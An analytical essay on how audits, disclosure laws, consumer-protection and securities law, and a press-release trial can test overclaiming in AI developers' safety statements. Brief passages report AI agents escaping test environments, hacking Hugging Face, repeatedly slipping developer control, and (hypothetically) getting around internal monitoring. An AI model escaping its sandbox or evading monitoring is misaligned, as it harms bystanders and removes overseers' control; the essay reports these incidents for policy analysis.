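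The same section contains the ban on misleading statements, so a literal reading requires the auditor to check also whether the company has misled anyone about catastrophic risk. This could become the most important part of the audit for catching overclaims. An auditor could compare each safety claim in a system card with the internal evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's survey. But the Act doesn't specify how to do this, and an auditor could instead confirm only that the company has a procedure for approving statements, without checking the statements themselves.

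The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but the auditor still depends on the developer to hire it again next year. It's also unclear whether a firm with other business from the developer would qualify. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture and is working with it to build up Accenture's evaluation work. A court might have to decide whether that is a financial interest or just payment for services.

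The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. METR's reviewers have had to negotiate for such access, which a company could refuse.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it with "appropriate redactions", along with a high-level summary. The company can't veto publication, which is a clear advantage over the terms of METR's early reviews. But it makes the redactions and writes the summary, so it could overclaim there too. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The Act doesn't expressly let the auditor tell the public whether the redactions hide anything important, as METR could in its November reviews. The state may not see much more than the public does, because the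 Act gives the attorney general access to the report "with redactions".

Gallagher's more basic objection is that an audit is worth little if the company has written itself an easy standard. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework.

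The usual remedy is for someone other than the companies to write the standard. In American financial auditing, an expert nonprofit sets the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that SB 53's lack of fixed requirements is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best requirements. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules but thinks the companies shouldn't either.

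### How two disclosures can expose each other

The laws also create records that someone can later compare with what a company tells the public about its risks in system cards, blog posts and interviews. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months.

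Suppose a company tells the state in a March summary that its models have repeatedly got around internal monitoring and that it considers the risk moderate. In April its chief executive tells a reporter that the company's internal use of AI poses almost no risk. Anyone who sees both statements can tell that at least one needs explaining. The summary is also evidence of what the company knew, so the company would find it hard to argue that it made the April statement in good faith. Similarly, an alarming public warning can reveal that a confidential summary left out the danger.

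*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) illustrates this with a case about driverless cars. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Federal and state rules required it to report what had happened, and the full account became public after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed, partly because the regulatory record differed so much from Cruise's public account. The court did not decide whether Cruise was liable.

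The court also distinguished between two descriptions of the cars. It dismissed the complaint about "fully driverless", because investors would have understood the phrase to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. But it let investors sue over "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition in an industry standard. AI developers rarely have such a standard for the terms they use. For example, "long-range autonomy" sounds as technical as "Level 4", but OpenAI had only indirect tests for it.

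None of this works unless someone sees both records. New York's law makes this fairly easy, because the office that receives the summaries must consider passing them to the attorney general. The route is less clear in California, where the Assembly committee's analysis mentions a power to pass on incident reports and employees' complaints, but not the quarterly summaries. Journalists and outside researchers can't compare the two records, because both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests.

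Employees could fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects staff who report violations to the attorney general, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the protection before the bill passed. The law therefore gives a safety researcher more protection for reporting a misleading sentence in a draft announcement than it gives the communications employee who wrote it.

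The comparison also does not reveal an error that appears in both documents. In February, Anthropic did not know that its filters were off for contractors, so a confidential summary based on the same information would have matched the public report.

### The EU code of practice

Gallagher notes that the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI puts similar obligations on the companies that sign it. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models before release. They also arrange outside evaluations, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. The public may see only a summary of the argument about risk that the AI Office receives.

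The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission request information from developers of general-purpose models and, from August 2026, fine them for incorrect or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. This power covers only what developers tell the regulator, so it isn't a general ban on misleading the public.

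### Does liability make companies say less?

Critics of SB 53 worry that lawyers will tell executives to avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, because a company that says nothing about it can't make a false statement about it. They fear the public will then learn less about dangers that the companies foresee.

Legal advice gives this worry some support. Pao and colleagues tell companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public because it is harder to measure against a definition. They also warn that words like "all", "every" and "fully" can turn a vague message into a testable claim. A lawyer following this advice might have questioned Anthropic's "as a whole" in February, which would have been an improvement, but might also have replaced a precise claim with an empty one. Courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, too vague for anyone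 to rely on, so the statement with the least legal risk for the company may also be the least informative.

Frameworks show a similar effect. Anthropic's compliance document is much less detailed than its voluntary policy, as one would expect if companies promise less when a promise is enforceable. This is a single example, and Anthropic kept publishing the voluntary policy.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to publish long system cards since January 2026. In August, Anthropic admitted that its February rating had been too low, although the admission could have helped a prosecutor. It also published criticism that part of its new report was too reassuring. SB 53 may even encourage such candour, because a company that discloses its doubts has a better claim to good faith.

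This evidence is weak, because nobody knows what the companies would have published without the law. They also had other reasons to disclose, including their own policies, pressure from Congress and, for Anthropic, a share sale. A better test would compare how the same companies' statements changed on subjects the ban covers and subjects it doesn't. If executives became vaguer about bioweapons in 2026 but not about job losses, the law would be a plausible cause.

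SB 53 also weakens the objection by limiting developers' ability to stay silent. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results, whenever they release a new frontier model. The law does little to stop companies from cutting back on interviews and other informal remarks, in which an executive might reveal more than the company has to.

It is hard to agree both with critics who think the fines are too small and with those who fear that companies will stop talking about safety. If a $1 million penalty is too small to stop a company from overclaiming, it is probably too small to scare the company into silence. But a public accusation or an investors' lawsuit could cost far more, so the law may discourage both overclaiming and disclosure more than the fine alone would.

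Punishing broken promises may be riskier than punishing false statements. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that its strict commitments created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But the pressure will grow if a company that crosses a threshold without the promised safeguards faces a fine as well as a delay. The company can relieve that pressure by promising less, as Anthropic did in its compliance framework, or by deciding that its model is below the threshold. The ban on misleading statements is meant to prevent the latter, but it depends on thresholds clear enough for a court to apply.

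## Consumer-protection and securities law applied to safety statements

A developer that calls a risk "very low" on weak evidence and turns out to be right has probably not made a false statement under SB 53. It could still be breaking an older, broader rule in US consumer-protection law, which requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. This rule is close to a legal ban on overclaiming, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied it to advertising since the early 1970s.

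### What counts as a reasonable basis

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy statement from 1983, the FTC looks for three things:

1. The company made a representation, openly or by implication, or left out something important.
2. The representation was likely to mislead consumers who were behaving reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it.

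The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The reasonable-basis rule requires a company to have grounds for any objective claim it makes, because making the claim implies that it has them. If it has none, the implied statement is false, even if the claim itself is true. A company that says "tests prove" must have the tests. If a company doesn't say how much evidence it has, the FTC decides how much it needs by considering the type of claim, the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of the evidence, and the amount of evidence experts in the field would expect.

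The evidence also has to exist when the company makes the claim. Months of public use later reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6, but that evidence couldn't have supported Anthropic's February claim about automated research.

It is much less clear whether the rule covers a risk report. The FTC would have to show that the rating mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's views on automated research. A developer could also argue that a risk report contributes to scientific and political debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. The rule fits sales pages and launch announcements better, though many of their phrases are too vague to count as objective claims.

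### Evolv's weapons scanners

In November 2024 the FTC settled a case against Evolv Technologies, which makes walk-through AI security scanners for the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. The company advertised that its AI could pick out weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, and that the scanners were more accurate, faster and cheaper to run than ordinary metal detectors.

According to the FTC's complaint, Evolv's scanners had missed weapons in schools and raised alarms over laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that an Evolv scanner had failed to detect. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity to catch more knives, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. Almost any scanner can catch more weapons if it also raises more false alarms, so Evolv's claims about detecting weapons and ignoring harmless items had to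 be tested together.

The BBC had earlier reported on a test in which Evolv's scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. Evolv left this result out of the published version of the test report and argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers. AI developers give a similar reason for redacting their safety tests, and it is sometimes a good one. But a company that withholds a bad result for security reasons can't also advertise as if the result didn't exist.

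The settlement banned Evolv from making unsupported claims about what its scanners could detect, and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and said the case concerned its past marketing, not the value of its technology. It paid no fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering customers' money in court. The larger financial risk comes from breaking a settlement order, which can bring fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

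The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, has brought cases over simpler claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had said that its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, although human workers had stepped in on the vast majority of them. Presto paid no fine, and none of the three companies admitted the charges. In each case the SEC only had to find out whether the AI did what the company said, which is easier than finding out whether it was safe.

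### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The announcement came a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

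On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, cited an unnamed source who said each was more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for marketing material and documents on security incidents and safeguards. It reportedly plans to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but not their contents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

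The request for marketing material matters most for overclaiming. With that material and the incident reports, FTC staff could compare a claim in an advertisement with the reports the company had when it published the claim. METR could make this kind of comparison for Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic let it. A company can challenge the FTC's demands in court, but it can't simply decline them. Still, a demand for documents isn't an accusation, and the FTC has not alleged that either company deceived anyone.

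*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR. If the FTC can obtain a reviewer's confidential notes, companies may tell reviewers such as METR less. On the other hand, the agency might see evidence that METR's agreements kept it from publishing. METR may be able to contest an FTC demand, because the agency has limited power over nonprofits.

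### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer-protection laws, and they have moved faster than the FTC. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. Its complaint has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General blames OpenAI's "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" for shootings, suicides and addiction among minors. It is much harder to prove that a statement caused a shooting than that it was misleading, so the state could fail to prove causation and still win on the claim that OpenAI misled consumers.

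On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The states mostly complain about ChatGPT's effects on users, alleging that it gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and encourages some people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on the testing of advanced models (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026).

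OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, and the Associated Press noted that all of the allegations might date from before then. That timing would help OpenAI argue that it doesn't need a court order to make it improve, but it wouldn't help much against the charge of deception, because a company must already have evidence for a claim when it makes it.

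"Adequate safety testing" will also be hard to judge. OpenAI tests its models and publishes many of the results, so the states would have to show what a reasonable customer expects "adequate" to mean.

California's suit concerns more specific assurances. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only from Hugging Face. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

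OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His comparison with other labs raises a reasonable point about fairness, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI told people the tests were under control. No court has tested any of the allegations, and the outcome will depend partly on OpenAI's exact words.

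The caption of California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's assurances about its test environment may not have been about risks that large. Money may be another reason. Unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have some freedom in how they count violations. If a court counted each of a million misled users separately, the maximum would be

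1,000,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The nuisance claim also covers people who never read OpenAI's assurances. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's tests, and consumer-protection law is mainly about people who relied on what a company told them.

### What changes when a developer sells shares

A US company must file a registration statement with the SEC before it offers shares to the public. Anthropic filed its statement on October 26, 2026, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2. It priced the shares at $83 on November 18, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

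Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to show that the company knew about the error. Directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives the banks and their lawyers a strong reason to question a safety claim before it becomes public.

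The potential damages are much larger than SB 53's fines. At $83 a share, $81.3 billion corresponds to about 980 million shares. Suppose a false safety statement came to light and the shares fell to $73. If every buyer sued and the statement explained the whole fall, the damages would be about

980 million × ($83 − $73) = $9.8 billion

In practice, damages would probably be lower, because many buyers sell early and the company can show that other news caused part of the fall. If the shares stay above $83, buyers have no damages to claim, however misleading the filing was.

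The SEC doesn't check whether a filing is true. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". An outside accountant has to audit the financial figures and can be sued over that audit, but nobody has to audit the statements about AI safety.

Anthropic's system cards and risk reports are separate documents, so these strict rules don't automatically apply to them. Investors can still sue over them under the general ban on securities fraud, but must show that the company knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

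### When an opinion can be false

Much of what developers write about risk is opinion. The Supreme Court explained how an opinion can break the 1933 Act in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company that had said it believed its contracts were legal. An honest opinion doesn't become illegal just because it proves wrong. But investors can sue in three situations, and each could arise with the sentence "we believe the risk of catastrophe is very low":

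- The company doesn't believe it. An investor might find internal messages in which the people who approved the sentence called the risk high.
- The opinion contains a false fact. If Anthropic had written "we believe the risk is very low because none of the 16 employees we surveyed thought the model met the threshold", the survey result would be a factual error inside the opinion.
- The company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion, and a reasonable investor would have expected something quite different. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that rates a risk without having tested the model would be in a similar position.

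The third situation is the most useful for catching overclaims, because it lets a court examine the evidence behind a judgment without deciding whether the judgment was right. But the Court made such cases hard to win. An opinion isn't misleading merely because the company left out some evidence against it, since investors know that people weigh conflicting evidence before forming an opinion.

### A slogan and a risk factor

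A company selling shares must also describe the main risks to the investment, in a section called "risk factors". Anthropic's section takes up 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes its work as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". In the filing, it warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which "could increase the likelihood of safety incidents", as Ortutay reported. The two statements are compatible, because a company can make safety a priority and still fail to achieve it. But a reader would learn only from the risk factor, not from the slogan, that Anthropic's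 safety measures may not keep up with its models.

Commentators disagree about how candid Anthropic's S-1 filing was. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted its warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had downplayed the danger "quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating problems with its models' behaviour as mostly ordinary.

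Comments from Anthropic's own staff give Mowshowitz some support. The State of AI reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. One employee's estimate isn't the company's position, but the "could" in the quoted warning fits a chance of 10% as well as one of 0.01%, so an investor who read only that warning wouldn't know that a senior researcher's estimate was so high.

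Risk factors are a poor guide to what a company believes, because warning of a risk helps protect the company legally if something goes wrong. Its lawyers therefore have reason to list every conceivable risk and little reason to say which ones are likely. Risk factors also focus on harm to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic's risk factors contain little about the risks to everyone else.

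A warning can be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility, and some US courts have let investors sue on this basis. When Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", it had already reported incidents in which its agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. A court would read the warning together with the rest of the filing and consider what investors already knew. Since Anthropic had disclosed such incidents before the sale, an investor would probably struggle to argue that it had hidden them.

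The filing was more informative than the August risk report about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report said the threshold was "not yet" met, while the filing used the words "may imminently meet." Fear of liability may have contributed to the change, but two more months of progress could also explain it.

### Which safety claims the law can test

These laws work best when a court can compare a claim with a record.

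| Claim | What a court could compare it with | How well the law can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Our filters cover every user | Settings and logs | Well |
| We monitor our tests constantly | Alerts, staffing records, incident reports | Well, if "constantly" has a clear meaning |
| None of the employees we surveyed thought the model met the threshold | The survey answers | Well, but a small error may not be material |
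| Our model is safer than its rivals | Tests of both models | Only if a relevant test exists |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Internal analysis and messages | Hardly at all, beyond whether the company believed it and had grounds for it |

The last claim is difficult because almost nothing that happens can refute it. A year without a catastrophe is likely whether the annual risk is 0.1% or 5%, and a catastrophe would not rule out a risk of 0.1%.

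Courts are also slow. The FTC's settlement with Evolv let schools cancel contracts they had signed up to two years and eight months earlier. The 2023 litigation against Meta over harm to children did not lead to a settlement until August 2026. AI developers often replace their models within months, so a ruling may come long after customers have stopped using the model it concerns. Investigations and lawsuits can start much sooner. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, about a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and California sued less than four months after the disclosure.

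A state may not get the evidence it seeks quickly. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order the company to hand over more.

Litigation is expensive for both sides, which makes it a poor way to correct a single sentence in a system card. It is more useful when a company has a written reason to doubt its public statements, as Anthropic did in the private version of its August risk report. An investor or regulator who obtained both versions could argue about the difference without proving how dangerous the models were.

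## A randomised trial of cautious wording in health press releases

Changing a sentence before release costs much less than suing over it afterwards. Most of the evidence on checks of AI safety claims comes from single cases, but a group at Cardiff University has tested cautious wording in a randomised trial of health press releases. Researchers had long complained that journalists exaggerate health news.

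### Where exaggeration in health news begins

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) investigated where exaggeration in health news came from. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories about the same research.

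The researchers counted a statement as exaggerated if it was stronger than anything comparable in the journal article. They rated the strength of causal claims on a seven-point scale. For example, if the article said that drinking wine is associated with cancer and the press release said that wine increases cancer risk, they counted the release's claim as exaggerated. They also looked for advice more direct than the article's, and for conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations.

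| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about humans from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. Sumner and colleagues didn't want readers to blame press officers instead of journalists, because scientists normally help draft the releases and approve them.

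The paper reports the link for causal claims as an odds ratio of 20, which is easy to misread. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

(0.81 / 0.19) / (0.18 / 0.82) ≈ 19

or about 20 before rounding. But 81% is only four and a half times 18%, so a headline that said exaggeration was "20 times more likely" would itself be an overclaim.

The study also can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. Some findings may be easy to exaggerate, so press officers and journalists could make the same mistake independently.

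### What the replication confirmed

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015. News stories exaggerated causal claims 82% of the time when the release did and 16% when it didn't, which was almost identical to the earlier result. For conclusions about humans, the figures were 72% and 9%.

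The result for advice did not replicate. News stories exaggerated advice slightly less often when the release had done so (49%) than when it hadn't (60%), but the difference was not significant. Bratton and colleagues think the problem was the definition of exaggerated advice. If a study links chocolate to better health, a responsible press officer might add a warning not to eat too much of it. The researchers would have had to count that warning as exaggerated advice if the journal article didn't include it.

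The share of releases that exaggerated what non-human research implied for humans fell from 36% to 21%. Over the same period, most of these universities signed an agreement to mention animals when publicising animal research. Some press officers had apparently left the animals out to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories, and Bratton and colleagues think the agreement probably explains the drop. If they are right, a simple shared disclosure rule reduced one kind of overclaim, though that was not its main purpose.

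The Cardiff group did the replication itself. A Dutch study, *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* (2018), is a more independent test. It covered 129 releases and 185 news stories and, according to Bratton and colleagues, also found a strong link between exaggeration in releases and exaggeration in the news.

### How the trial worked

Testing whether changing a press release changes the news requires changing some releases at random. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) did this in *Claims of causality in health news*, using 312 releases from nine UK press offices at universities, journals and research funders. They registered their plan in advance.

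1. A press office sent the researchers a release shortly before issuing it.
2. The researchers assigned it at random to one of four groups.
3. They suggested edits, depending on the group.
4. The office accepted, changed or rejected the suggestions and issued the release as usual.
5. Two researchers who did not know the group coded the resulting news, 2,257 stories in all.

The first kind of edit matched the causal wording to the design of the study. For an experiment, where researchers change something and see what happens, the release could say that wine "increases" or "can increase" cancer risk. For an observational study, where they only record what people do, it had to say "may increase" or "is associated with". Earlier research by the group found that readers see "can cause" as stronger than "may cause", but don't consistently see "may cause" as stronger than "is associated with".

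The second kind of edit added a sentence about what the study could prove, for example, that it was observational and did not show that wine had caused the cancer. Some releases got both. In the control group, the researchers suggested only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

### Two ways to read the results

Adams and colleagues analysed the trial in two ways. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not the press offices took the advice. An as-treated analysis compares releases by their actual wording, regardless of group. A claim is "aligned" here if its strength fits the study design.

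| What the news contained | By random assignment: with and without the suggestion | By what the release said: with and without the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned headline | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Aligned main claim | 62% and 60% (not significant) | 67% and 39% |
| Statement on whether the study shows cause | 15% and 10% (not significant) | 20% and under 1% |

Only the comparisons by random assignment fairly test cause and effect, and they show very little difference. The other comparisons show large differences, but the press offices chose the final wording themselves. A careful office might also choose less sensational studies or speak more cautiously to reporters, and either could lead to better headlines. Adams and colleagues point out that journalists read press releases, so some causal effect is likely, but we can't tell from this how much of the 28-point difference in headlines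 comes from the wording.

The randomised comparison was weak because the groups ended up with similar releases. The researchers assigned 144 releases to get suggestions on causal wording. Of these, 55 were already aligned and 30 made no causal claim. Press offices rejected the suggestions for another 24. The remaining 35, about a quarter, changed. The researchers suggested only 22 headline changes, and the offices accepted nine.

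Meanwhile, many releases that got no such suggestions were cautious anyway. In the end 76% of headlines were aligned in the groups with suggestions and 70% in the groups without. Suppose that the whole 28-point difference in the as-treated analysis really was due to wording. The randomised comparison should then have found a difference of only about

(0.76 − 0.70) × 28 ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The trial found four points, and even that result is less solid than it looks.

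| Suggestions | Press releases | News headlines that were aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym only (control) | 89 | 52% |
| Causal wording | 64 | 49% |
| Statement about cause | 79 | 52% |
| Both | 80 | 62% |

The improvement came entirely from the group that got both kinds of suggestion. Releases that got suggestions on causal wording alone led to slightly worse headlines than control releases did. The trial was too small to study combinations reliably, so this could be chance. If so, the overall difference might be partly chance too.

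The press offices rejected 24 of 59 suggestions for the main claim (41%), even though they had volunteered for the trial. However, their drafts were already more cautious than releases from 2014 and 2015. Explicit caveats about cause had risen from under 10% of releases on observational studies to over 30% of drafts, before the researchers suggested anything. The offices may have written more carefully because they knew they were being watched, or careful offices may have been more likely to join.

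### Whether caution costs coverage

The trial found no sign that cautious wording reduces news coverage, as press officers might reasonably fear. When releases were compared by random assignment, 55% got coverage both with and without suggestions on causal wording. In the as-treated analysis, the figures were 58% and 60%. The paper's abstract and main text are inconsistent about which figure belongs to the aligned releases, but the difference is too small to matter either way.

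In the as-treated analysis, 66% of releases with an explicit caveat got coverage, compared with 52% of the rest. The caveats may not have caused this difference, since press offices may take more care over studies they expect to make the news. When releases were compared by random assignment, 53% of those with the suggestion and 56% of those without it got coverage, which is not a significant difference.

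The trial found no evidence of lost coverage, but it does not rule out a loss either. For causal wording, the interval around the randomised result includes a 30% fall in the odds of coverage, which would lower a release's chance of coverage from 55% to about 46%. Because the groups ended up with such similar releases, the randomised comparison was also nearly as bad at detecting lost coverage as at detecting better headlines.

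Other studies' results are mostly consistent with the trial's. In 2014, Sumner and colleagues found that exaggerated releases got coverage about seven percentage points more often for each kind of exaggeration, but none of the differences was significant. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, studied 534 releases from leading journals. Exaggerated advice was associated with less coverage and exaggerated causal claims with more, though the second difference was not quite significant. The main exception is the Dutch study, which found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news, with an interval from 1.02 to 2.04.

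Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, ran experiments, which avoided the problem of press offices choosing their own wording. Readers who saw a story with a caveat thought the researchers were more cautious but found the story just as interesting. Neither caveats nor hedged headlines affected which releases journalism students chose to publish in a mock newsroom.

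Cautious wording may be more likely to limit reach on social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed more than two million Twitter posts about research, using a language model to score how uncertain each one sounded. Among posts by the same person, a post that was one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer shares. In an experiment, 292 participants were also less willing to share uncertain versions of a message, and trusted them less.

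However, the experiment compared two extremes. In one pair, the confident version said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" protein absorption, while the uncertain version said that the study "suggests" the probiotic "might potentially enhance" it. A press officer could honestly write "may enhance" instead of using three hedges, and the experiment doesn't show how many shares that wording would lose. A 4% loss of shares is also small enough to accept for the sake of accuracy.

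### Before and after the 2014 paper

The Cardiff group also studied whether its own criticism had changed anything. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared press releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015, just after the original paper appeared. The releases came from the same 20 universities and from the BMJ, which had published that paper. To avoid bias, the group removed references to the year from the texts before coding them.

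Causal overstatements fell from 28% of releases (95% confidence interval 16% to 45%) to 13% (6% to 25%). The difference was only just significant, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.03 to 6.97. The sample was small, with 98 releases across both years.

Bratton and colleagues did not claim credit, noting that their evidence was correlational, that others had also been criticising health news, and that press offices had changed staff. The rate in 2011 was only 19%, measured slightly differently, so 2014 may simply have been a bad year. A comparison group would have helped, such as universities in a country where the paper got little attention.

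In the news, overstatements fell from 30% to 20%, which was not significant. Bratton and colleagues showed that they should have expected a smaller change there. Roughly 70% of news stories overstate when the release does, and 15% do so when it doesn't, which gives

2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 30%

2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 22%

Even if press offices halve their overstatements, then, the news improves by only about a quarter, because journalists add some of their own.

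The study also found that an estimated 40% of the journal articles already made causal claims from correlational evidence. Bratton and colleagues left these articles out when they calculated the rates for press releases. A press release that faithfully repeated an overstated article was therefore not counted as exaggerated, even though it passed the overclaim on to readers.

*Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* traced the same problem in 41 medical trials, looking for "spin", or wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. The press release and the news repeated spin from the article's abstract in 16 of 17 cases, while only 3 of 24 releases added spin when the abstract had none. Editing press releases can do little about spin that reviewers and journal editors have already let through.

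### Whether exaggerated wording changes what readers believe

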